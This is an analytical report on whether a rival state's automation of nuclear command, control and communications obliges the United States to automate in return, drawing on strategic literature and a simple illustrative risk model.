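# Whether a rival's nuclear automation compels a state to automate in return

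## Nuclear command, automation and what matching a rival would mean

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, sensors, procedures and links that detect a nuclear attack, help a leader decide how to respond and carry launch orders to the forces. Machines have done some of this work since the 1950s, when the United States began feeding radar data to computers to track Soviet bombers. Their share is growing, and experts disagree about whether the United States must hand more of its nuclear warning and response to machines if Russia or China does.

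If a rival's automation does compel a response in kind, one state's choice can push the others towards faster procedures involving fewer people, and restraint is safe only when everyone agrees to it. If it doesn't, Washington can judge each use of automation by whether it improves the American system, and can keep its declared policy whatever Moscow and Beijing do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes that policy as keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Russian and Chinese militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command, in search of what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air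 Force general, warns that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising.

In this report, nuclear automation means having a machine perform a step in warning, assessment, decision or launch that a person would otherwise perform. Matching means automating the same step because a rival has done so. A state that responds to Russian automation by building another submarine is therefore not matching it.

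### From sensor to launch

American NC3 consists of some 250 separate systems working under one rule, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives as "always/never". The system must always carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and must never allow a launch or detonation without one. A machine that forwards an order after its operators have died helps meet the "always" requirement, but it violates the "never" requirement if it acts on a bad reading.

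Fixed-rule automation and machine learning fail in different ways. Fixed-rule automation follows if-then instructions that people wrote in advance, so the same input always produces the same output and an engineer can trace the reason. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that nuclear forces have used it for decades. It does badly in situations its designers did not foresee. Machine learning extracts patterns from training data and can pick up ones that nobody thought to write down. But an enemy can fool it with doctored inputs or corrupt the data it learns from. Designers would also have to train a nuclear warning algorithm on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones, as Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026).

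Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then follow the missile in mid-course. Warning systems have long used fixed rules for the first sorting of these signals. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the practice to early missile-warning radars, whose processors filtered cluttered returns, and to the satellites of the 1970s, which separated missile plumes from background heat. Developers are now applying machine learning to the same step. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare a launch's infrared signature with earlier ones or detect a faulty sensor.

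Officers then have to assess what the sensors have found. Before the American system reports an attack to the president, it draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A computer can check by rule that the two agree. It can also merge far more feeds than a watch officer could read. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a tool at the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD that fuses data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. But Agahi notes that judging what a launch means, as opposed to detecting it, takes political and military context that a machine may lack.

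The usual example is from 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz and his co-authors point out that the screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike" when the sensors had registered only a flash of light. Such a display encourages automation bias, people's habit of deferring to a machine they trust.

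Only the president can decide to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders, hears their assessment, chooses from a book of prepared plans (or asks for a new one, if there is time) and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. A machine could support this decision by drafting options or simulating how an adversary would react to each; Hays imagines something like a war game running in near real time. The Soviet Union built a crude early version, a program called VRYAN that tracked the balance of forces and was supposed to show when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. Horowitz and colleagues report that intelligence officers tended to supply it with material that fitted their leaders' fears, and that its output then reinforced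 those fears. A machine could also make the choice itself, but American policy rules this out.

Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Fixed rules suit this work. One American system, in service from 1968, needed a person to start it but could then keep transmitting launch messages even if an attack destroyed the command centres. In the 1960s the United States also developed a rocket to broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. Learning systems might also find a way round jamming or a cut link faster than an operator could.

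At the end of the chain of command, crews compare the codes in the order with codes in their safes, and two people must act together. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, estimated that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines would need about 15 minutes, and bombers would need about eight hours to get near their targets. Automation already helps with aiming, though no acknowledged American system does without the crew. Russia and the United States can both reportedly retarget their whole missile forces in ten seconds.

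### The clock

A missile fired from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, while one fired from a submarine near the US coast may take about 15.

To launch silo-based missiles before an incoming attack lands, the order has to go out about five minutes before impact on Blair's figures, or roughly 25 minutes into a 30-minute flight. Before then, satellites must detect the attack, radars must confirm it, and the president's advisers must be reached and the president briefed. Blair reports that some advisers have failed to join the call during exercises and real alerts. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that these steps leave the president under ten minutes. Blair writes that in some situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, with six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. If the flight takes 15 minutes, the order is due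 at minute ten, and detection and the conference must also fit within those ten minutes.

Automation can enter this calculation in two ways. It can shorten assessment or transmission by, say, two minutes, which gives the president two more minutes to decide but, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, leaves fewer points at which somebody might catch a mistake. It can also take over the decision itself, so that the president no longer needs time to decide.

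The deadline applies only to a government that intends to launch before the incoming warheads arrive. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president could also delay, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and missiles on submarines might survive. Most of the subject's terms describe ways to meet or avoid that deadline.

### Retaliating late, early or without leaders

A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. The standard means of delivering one is a submarine on patrol, which according to Blair can wait months for orders. A survivable force consists of the weapons and command links that would remain usable after an enemy's best first strike. It includes the links because a submarine that could not receive an order would not retaliate.

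A government rides out an attack if it waits until the attack has landed and been confirmed before deciding how to respond. For example, a president might move to an airborne command post, count the detonations and only then send orders to the submarines. Launch on warning means firing, for example from silos, after sensors such as satellites and radar indicate an attack but before its warheads arrive. The term "launch under attack" has no settled meaning. The Congressional Research Service uses it for a prompt launch before most enemy warheads detonate, while Hays uses it for a launch after the first ones have detonated. Blair maintains that the American military never accepted riding out in practice, and quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that planners built a process that pushed presidents towards launching early.

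Decapitation is an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation. One example would be a missile from a nearby submarine that hits Washington before the president can get out. Britain prepares for this with letters from the prime minister that submarine captains would open if all communications failed. Predelegation goes further by giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan predelegated extensively, and the United States rolled the practice back at the end of the Cold War.

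Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, such as by striking missile silos, to limit retaliation. First-strike stability exists when counterforce looks too weak to be worth trying, so neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted. Two states that each keep nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea come close to this condition.

### What a rival might automate

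"Russia has automated its nuclear forces" could mean several things, and they would leave the United States in quite different positions.

A rival might automate its warning system. Horowitz and colleagues, citing the researcher Lora Saalman, report that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. An automated system tuned to the Chinese priority would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Americans would then face a higher risk of a mistaken launch, but their own ability to retaliate would not change. A well-made system could just as well reduce false alarms, which would make both countries safer.

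Automated retaliation after a decapitation strike, which the Soviet Union pursued in part with its Perimeter system, defeats any plan to win by killing the leadership. It does not reduce the rival's own second-strike capability. It does add the risk of a malfunction, which endangers a rival that never intended to attack as much as one that was planning to.

Automated attack planning could affect whether the other side can retaliate. Algorithms that sift satellite, drone and sonar data might find mobile launchers and submarines quickly enough to target them. Shanahan argues that a reliable capability to do this would erode confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to strike first. The capability need not be part of NC3. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2025) points out that autonomous systems outside the nuclear forces can threaten a second strike if they have counterforce potential.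 Horowitz and colleagues are more guarded, since a disarming strike requires tracking in real time, which is much harder than finding one submarine once. A rival's automation of this kind could weaken the United States' ability to retaliate, but it is also the kind where the benefit of copying is least obvious, because American targeting software would not hide American submarines.

Finally, a government could use automation to threaten, by announcing that a machine will fire if an enemy crosses a stated line. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, lays out the reasoning. An ordinary nuclear threat depends on a person who may lose his nerve, while an automated one removes some of that human choice and so may be easier to believe. Their 2026 essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, again argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Horowitz and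 earlier co-authors had already identified a problem, which is that automation resides in software and is therefore hard to show to an enemy. They compare it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it from the window. However strong such a threat is, it changes bargaining without destroying any submarines or shortening any missile's flight.

### Needing to match and choosing to match

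Whether the United States must match a rival's nuclear automation is really two questions. One is whether the country would be worse off if it left the step its rival has automated in human hands. The other is whether states in fact follow when a rival automates. The answers can differ. A government may copy a rival out of fear, or because one of its armed services wanted the program anyway, and be no safer for it. It may also have good reason to match a rival and never do so.

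For the question about interests, the most important evidence is how many weapons and communication links would survive a surprise attack, how long an order would take to reach the surviving weapons, and whether automating a step in American nuclear command would change either figure. Opinions add little, because a panel of officers can sincerely believe that matching is necessary and be wrong.

Claims about how states behave need other kinds of evidence, all of which have limitations. Past cases involve real decisions with real stakes, but there are few of them and governments kept the details secret. Current programmes show what states are buying, but seldom why. If three countries adopt similar software in the same decade, each may be reacting to the others or using what computers can now do. Only the first would be matching, and distinguishing the two requires evidence about timing and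 motive. Survey experiments can isolate a single cause, but most participants will never face the decision, and players in a war game know that their choices won't kill anyone. Expert surveys record what informed people expect.

Secrecy makes both questions harder to answer. According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, machine learning clearly contributes to many NC3 systems now, but the yearbook can only assume that the main uses are support tasks such as maintenance and training. Governments trying to match a rival will therefore often be reacting to a guess about what it has automated.

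Horowitz concedes in his 2026 article that there is still too little evidence to assess AI's effect on nuclear stability empirically. He also objects that many alarming forecasts assume states will act against their own interests, for instance by giving up control of escalation that their leaders badly want to keep. He expects that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. If he is right, a rival's automation should have little effect on a state with that confidence and a much larger effect on one without it.

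## The argument that a rival's automation forces a response in kind

The best-known case for letting a machine order American nuclear retaliation comes from Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two specialists who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, they wrote that the United States may need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Most of their argument is about how few minutes a president would have to decide, although the title can make the proposal sound like a plan to copy Moscow, since "Dead hand" is the nickname of the Soviet system Perimeter.

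### Too little time to decide

Lowther and McGiffin start by claiming that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave American leaders less time to respond than the old ones did. Missiles had already cut the warning time from hours, when the threat was Soviet bombers, to 30 minutes or less. Lowther and McGiffin expect hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles to cut it again, and quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also worry that an enemy would begin by firing cruise missiles, which fly low and take roundabout routes, at the American command system.

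They next argue that NC3 may be too slow for this, because by their estimate the president would have six minutes at most to decide. The current modernisation plan mainly swaps old components for new versions, which in their view doesn't solve the problem. They also argue that an enemy holds back only while it believes it can't prevent American retaliation, and that a command system that looks too slow weakens that belief.

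So Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. A machine would then detect the attack, pick the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019) points out in *Strangelove redux* that such a system wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before firing.

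Critics disagreed about the first premise. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Bad Idea*, allowed that it might be correct and attacked only the remedy. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected both. He noted that Russia's Avangard glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more warning, and that submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. He thought Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defences. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argued instead that gliders manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them, which cuts the time to decide to single digits.

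These claims may conflict less than they seem to. A ballistic missile carries the glider up, and infrared satellites can detect that missile's plume as early as ever. Radar, which has to confirm the launch, may detect the glider late. In that case the president would still learn of a launch early but would have less time between confirmation and impact. This loss is real but smaller than the 2019 article suggests.

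Having less time to respond doesn't by itself justify letting a machine decide. Faster detection could give the president back some of the lost minutes, as Horowitz observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Anyone who argues from a slow command system to an automated decision has to show that the remaining minutes would be too few even with the best software at every other step, and that the president can't simply wait. Lowther and McGiffin assert the first but don't really claim the second, since waiting is one of the options they consider.

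They also acknowledge that the program AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go through repeated practice, which nuclear war does not allow. They therefore think a narrow system, which would help people detect an attack and choose among prepared plans, is more feasible than one that learns for itself. They concede that such a system might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". Their technical discussion supports a decision aid rather than their main proposal, a machine that responds by itself.

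O'Brien contrasted war with Go, in which both players can always see where the stones are. In a war, the enemy will feed false data to some sensors and destroy others. CSIS asked whether a machine should have to be 95 or 99 per cent confident before it fires. It also recalled that in November 1979 a missile warning system mistakenly received a test scenario of a Soviet attack, and officers exposed the error by checking with a separate radar system. Keeping a person in place doesn't guarantee such a check. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would never trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been corroborating evidence when there had been none.

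Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics expect perfection from machines but not from people, who also make mistakes under stress. He argued that layers of safeguards have kept human error from causing a nuclear war and could do the same for AI's errors. He also predicted that the technology would improve quickly. It did, and some of the critics' examples, such as a face-recognition program that confused members of Congress with criminals, are now dated. But the shortage of data remains. Decades of peacetime records can show how often a machine would raise a false alarm in peacetime, but not how often it would err during a war, with an enemy jamming its sensors, or how often it would miss a real attack.

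### Four options, one of them automation

Automation is the last of four remedies that Lowther and McGiffin discuss. The first is a stronger second strike, which would let the United States absorb a surprise attack before choosing a response. This would require radical changes to a modernisation plan already due to cost $494 billion over ten years, such as putting new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They also list more serious drawbacks. The enemy's first strike would kill many Americans, possibly including the country's leaders, and would damage both the arsenal and the command system. Still, they accept that such forces could persuade an enemy that striking first isn't worth the risk.

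Another remedy is to improve intelligence on an enemy's preparations and strike before it does, a policy they sum up as "kill or be killed". They call this antithetical to American values but possibly better than destruction. The United States could instead put nuclear cruise missiles near Russian and Chinese territory, so that leaders there also lose decision time and agree to negotiate. They believe this approach led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but admit that it fails if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part. They turn to automation after finding drawbacks in all of these options.

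The case against a stronger second strike is weaker than it looks. Field reports their point that a second strike means a first strike has already landed somewhere. That is true, but an automated launch wouldn't stop warheads already in flight either. It could get American missiles out of their silos before the warheads hit, and it might destroy some enemy weapons still on the ground. It would save American cities mostly by deterring the attack, and by their own account a stronger second strike could do that too. The comparison then depends on which system deters better and which is more likely to go wrong.

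Lowther and McGiffin make the most famous argument for an American dead hand, but they don't claim that one is necessary. They want the United States to deal with the loss of time, and they write that its choice of remedy is "not our primary concern".

### How much the rival's machines matter

Rivals' automation plays a small part in the article's argument. The article lists "weaponized artificial intelligence" among the technologies that reduce the time available to respond, but nearly all the detail concerns missiles. It cites a former Russian missile commander who said that Perimeter still works and has improved, but it never argues that Perimeter's existence obliges the United States to build a similar system. The case rests on lost time, so it would be just as strong if Russia scrapped Perimeter. It would be very weak if Russia kept only slow, easily tracked missiles, even if Russia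 automated its whole command system.

Lowther's reply to critics confirms this reading. He calls shrinking decision time the "fundamental premise" of the article. He separately argues that competition with Russia and China, "unencumbered by Western values", may force the United States to adopt technologies its leaders now rule out. He thinks fear and self-interest usually defeat morality. This comes much closer to an argument for matching, but it is a prediction about how the United States will behave under pressure, and it doesn't show that giving in would make the country safer.

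General Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, held a similar view of the rivals but drew the opposite conclusion. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) quotes his response to the claim that America needs a dead hand: "No. We do not." He said he didn't see the same rigour in testing in Russia or China as in the United States, and he treated that rigour as an American strength.

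Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, took a middle position. They wrote that rivals were probably already adding new kinds of AI to their NC3 and that the United States had to respond, though not with a machine authorised to launch. They identified 99 American NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged about 39 per cent of them plausible candidates for deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI. Many of the likely uses were in signal processing and radio links. Automating these functions would be a response to a rival's automation, but it would match the rival only if the rival had automated the same functions.

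Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in March 2024 in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The wider debate has since moved towards AI in general and towards pressures that don't depend on missile speed.

### Fear of being left behind

A state may automate because it thinks its rival is getting ahead, even if the rival's system doesn't work or doesn't exist. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to put more automation and AI into its nuclear forces.

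Secrecy makes the fear worse. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that limits on nuclear AI would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. If an American planner can't tell whether a Russian program advises officers or replaces them, assuming that it replaces them looks prudent. An essay in AI Frontiers contrasts AI with ships and tanks, which a rival can count. In the 1950s Americans believed first in a "bomber gap" and then in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and neither existed. The AI Frontiers essay also suggests that leaders treat AI as all or nothing. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, or 16 per cent, yet few leaders would feel safe with that share of a rival's AI capability.

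There is little evidence so far that this fear has affected nuclear command. As their American example, Su and colleagues cite Washington's 2025 withdrawal of new restrictions on AI, which they link to concern about competition with China. They concede that the withdrawal doesn't necessarily affect US nuclear forces.

The fear leads a state to match its rival only if leaders believe that the rival's automation gives it an advantage and that only the same automation would cancel it. The first is easy to believe, but the second often turns out to be wrong when examined. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects AI to spill over unavoidably into nuclear forces, but he also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because others "copy it or come up with something better". One of his main examples is tracking mobile targets such as submarines and missiles. Copying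 a rival's tracker would not hide a country's own launchers.

Su and colleagues write that a worried state could protect its second strike without copying its rival, by building more silos, making its missiles mobile or adopting launch on warning. They cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on the danger that AI and better sensors pose to missile submarines. The report recommended road-mobile missiles in response.

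Launch on warning is the least reassuring of these alternatives because it needs very good early warning, which later creates demand for faster software. Su and colleagues say that AI has not yet been directly linked to launch-on-warning efforts, though many nuclear-armed states have explored using it for early warning.

### Conventional war at machine speed

Pressure can also come from automation outside the nuclear forces. Armies want AI so they can act faster than their opponents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that this may make countries fear losing a conventional war so quickly that their leaders would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even to avoid decapitation.

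In *'Skynet' Revisited*, Klare (2020) describes new missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads and reach a command centre in as little as five minutes, so the defenders would have to guess which kind of warhead was coming. Something close to this happened in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan and hit an air base near Pakistani nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues quote an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear, and they see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. The United States is much farther from its rivals, although its bases in the Pacific and the far north are not.

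Horowitz expects the fear to make launch on warning and predelegation more attractive. Both are dangerous, and neither requires a machine to decide anything. Nuclear automation would be the response only if a conventional attack threatened the leaders or their links to the forces, and if software dealt with that threat better than moving the leaders or authorising others to act. Horowitz also doubts that the pressure is as new as it sounds, since nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional fighting has gone badly. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

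A state that turned to nuclear automation out of fear of a rival's automated conventional forces would not strictly be matching the rival. To match, the United States would automate its own conventional command, which it is doing. But that could affect nuclear command too. Klare quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calling the Pentagon's new network for conventional operations and its nuclear command system "intertwined". Software that the armed forces adopt to keep up in a conventional war could therefore shape what a president sees in a nuclear one, even if nobody had decided to match a rival's nuclear automation.

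### Each side's fear of the other's first strike

The economist Thomas Schelling described another source of pressure, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He gave the example of a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

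A simple calculation shows what automation can change. Suppose a country would lose S if it were struck first and F if it started the war, where F is smaller because the country would have destroyed some of the enemy's weapons. Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to attack. The country's expected loss is p × S if it waits, compared with a certain loss of F if it attacks. Attacking looks better once p exceeds F/S, so with F at 60 and S at 100, its leaders would have to think an enemy attack more than 60 per cent likely. The fear is reciprocal because each side's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the other side's estimate is.

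Different kinds of automation change these numbers in different ways. Software that finds an enemy's missile launchers lowers F for the side that owns it, so that side needs less provocation to attack. A system that guarantees retaliation raises F for its enemy almost to S, so the enemy gains almost nothing by going first. Error-prone automated warning raises p for everyone. Klare imagines several countries with such systems, each misreading the others' precautions as preparations for an attack and taking precautions of its own, until the cycle ends in what he calls a "flash war".

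A state that fears a first strike has a reason to automate its retaliation if it believes the enemy is counting on killing its leaders, and if the enemy would know that the system existed. It has much less reason if it mainly fears for its missiles, because software that fires them promptly might also fire them by mistake. The incentive does not depend on what the enemy has automated, since a country with a vulnerable leadership would have it even against an enemy that used no AI. That country could also respond by dispersing its leaders or, more dangerously, by planning to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin's pre-emption option would make it policy to act on the fear Schelling described. Their idea of basing missiles close to Russia and China would deliberately give those governments the same fear, and with it the same reason to automate.

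### Pressure from inside the country

Sometimes a government copies a rival because somebody at home wants it to. Reiner and Wehsener expect that NC3 will probably absorb whatever technology it can, since "that is how the defense contracting world keeps its bread buttered". Klare cites an official projection of $77 billion for NC3 modernisation over ten years, and those seeking a share can point to a Chinese or Russian program to support their case. The rules also leave some room for automation. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command.

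Politics, however, discourages automating launch decisions. AI Frontiers argues that no president would give up the most important decision of his life and that voters would punish one who tried, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Software will therefore probably spread in parts of NC3 that voters never hear about, but not to the launch decision.

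Autocracies may have their own reasons to automate. Horowitz suggests that a ruler who distrusts his officers might welcome algorithms that leave fewer people between himself and a launch. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate the choice to launch, and notes that in China one man holds that authority. Both can be right, because a ruler could have machines carry out his orders in place of officers and still keep the decision for himself. If Beijing or Moscow automated to guard against disobedient officers, the United States would be copying a solution to a problem it has to a much smaller degree.

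Domestic pressure to automate counts as matching only if the rival's program is decisive. If contractors and the armed services would have got the same software anyway, the rival's program only helped them justify it. A fair test is how urgently the Pentagon treats nuclear automation. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" there to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. That suggests there is no strong pressure of any kind at present, though the discovery of an unmistakable new Russian or Chinese system could quickly change this.

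## The argument that survivable forces remove the need for speed

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own bomber and missile programmes and promised to match Soviet weapons. Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought this response misread the race. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that a country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one, and that a bigger or newer force doesn't guarantee this. One outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber could wreck a great many supersonic jets on the ground. Copying the enemy's weapons may therefore do nothing to increase the retaliation that would get through after the enemy's best first strike.

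Wohlstetter's main example was the Thor and Jupiter missiles that Washington was placing in Europe, which seemed an obvious way to match Soviet rockets. The Soviet Union could hit bases that close with 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver to the United States, and with very little warning. Missiles that couldn't survive such an attack would add little to deterrence, but they could still strike first, and Wohlstetter worried that Soviet leaders would conclude that the United States meant to do so. Matching the Soviet rockets could therefore have made the United States less safe.

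Wohlstetter thought a second strike was hard to achieve. A retaliatory force has to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must then survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers would deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving on the ground, even in a strong shelter, at about one in a million.

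Thomas Schelling wrote that if two countries can each destroy the other's forces by shooting first, they are in a Western gun duel, and waiting is extremely risky. If both can retaliate whatever happens, neither has to hurry, and both can take precautions against accidents. American bombers, for instance, would take off on warning but turn back unless they received a further order, whereas missiles can't be reliably recalled.

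Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, applied this reasoning to wars that nobody had planned. He pointed out that a meteor on a radar screen can start a war only through somebody's decision, and people make that decision in a hurry only if they expect to lose a great deal by being late. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can wait for better evidence. Its enemy knows this and has less reason to fear a hasty launch, so it can wait too.

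He gave the example of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Even if this practice causes more accidents, he wrote, it may make accidental war less likely, because a country with bombers safely aloft is under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning.

Schelling also noticed that better warning and better protection compete for the same money. A government can buy sensors that let it launch before an attack lands, or forces that don't need warning, such as missile submarines. A leader who relies on fast reaction faces an awful choice every time the alarm sounds, and Schelling doubted that a leader would act "with the alacrity of an electronic computer". He preferred forces that didn't require such speed, whereas Lowther and McGiffin later proposed using a computer to achieve it.

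The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority loses most of its meaning once each side can destroy the other even after absorbing its best attack. A faster command system is a form of superiority, so on this view it matters only if it lets a state prevent retaliation.

Horowitz and colleagues applied the argument to automation in 2019. Automation offers speed but creates new risks of accidents, and the speed is of little use to a state that is already sure it can retaliate. If that state's sensors miss a real attack, it can still respond afterwards. A state that expects to lose its weapons or command links in an attack doesn't have that assurance, so it may automate its warning, targeting or even launches. They present this as a general tendency and expect exceptions.

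Horowitz's own version of the argument, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, holds only "all else being equal" and concerns the confidence a state would have without AI. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said more bluntly that for a state with a robust second strike "it doesn't matter how fast somebody is coming at you".

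These are predictions about what states will do. Simple arithmetic helps answer the separate question of whether a confident state is right to leave its retaliation to humans.

### An illustrative model

The numbers here are invented, and only the structure is meant seriously. Compare a state that rides out an attack before deciding with one that lets a machine launch its retaliation. Five quantities matter:

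- *a* is the yearly chance that an enemy would attack if retaliation were impossible.
- *s* is the chance that retaliation succeeds if the state waits.
- *r* is the same chance if the state automates.
- *f* is the yearly chance that the state's own machine launches by mistake.
- *q* is the yearly chance that a rival launches by mistake.

Suppose that retaliation deters in proportion to its chance of success. The yearly chance of a deliberate attack is then *a*(1 − *s*) for the state that waits and *a*(1 − *r*) for the state that automates. If every disaster counts as equally bad, the total risks are:

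Waiting: *a*(1 − *s*) + *q*

Automating: *a*(1 − *r*) + *q* + *f*

Automating is safer only if *f* is less than *a*(*r* − *s*).

Let *a* be 1 per cent and *r* be 0.99. If *s* is 0.95, the annual chance of attack is 0.05 per cent if the state waits and 0.01 per cent if it automates. Automation is then worth having only if the annual chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.04 per cent, or once in 2,500 years. If *s* is 0.5, that limit rises to about once in 200 years. In a crisis *a* might rise to, say, a rate of 20 per cent a year, and all the limits would rise in proportion.

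| Chance that retaliation succeeds if the state waits (*s*) | Highest acceptable *f* in an ordinary year (*a* = 1%) | Highest acceptable *f* in a crisis (*a* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.19% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | 9.8% |

Mistakes are more likely in a crisis, because forces move in unfamiliar ways and an enemy may be jamming the sensors. This weakens the apparent case, based on the crisis figures, for a machine that leaders switch on only when tension rises, which is how the Soviet Union reportedly meant to use Perimeter. The condition can also be written as *f*/*a* < *r* − *s*, so if a crisis makes both an attack and a mistaken launch twenty times more likely, the choice doesn't change. Leaders would also have to decide when to switch the machine off. Schelling foresaw this difficulty with any extraordinary alert, since each side fears an attack if it relaxes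 first.

The risk of a rival's mistaken launch, *q*, appears in both totals, so it cancels. Suppose Russia automated its launch decision and *q* rose from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent a year. Americans would be in far more danger, and Washington would have good reason to protest, negotiate or offer to share warning data. But because an American machine couldn't prevent a mistaken Russian launch, the limit on *f* would still be 0.04 per cent.

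A rival's automation changes the choice only if it lowers *s* or raises *a*. Software that found American submarines would lower *s*. Automated conventional forces might raise *a* if they sped up wars so much that more of them reached the point where a nuclear attack looked tempting. If *s* fell from 0.95 to 0.85, the limit on *f* would rise from 0.04 to 0.14 per cent, making automation easier to justify.

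Even then, the state could instead raise *s* to 0.99 with quieter submarines or additional radio links, which would bring the whole benefit of the machine without its mistakes. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, recommend strengthening the second strike instead of building a dead hand. The model leaves out money, however, and a government that can't afford the submarines may still face the original choice.

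### How far the assumptions matter

Schelling's argument suggests that *q* doesn't quite cancel, because a rival grows more nervous when it faces a force that might fire quickly. If American automation raised Russia's chance of a mistaken launch by 0.02 percentage points, it would use up half of the 0.04 per cent allowance before the American machine had made any mistakes of its own. Automation could also make a rival's mistake more destructive, which counts further against matching. If the rival launched a single missile by mistake, a president who waited might hold the catastrophe to one city, whereas a machine set to retaliate could turn it into a full nuclear war.

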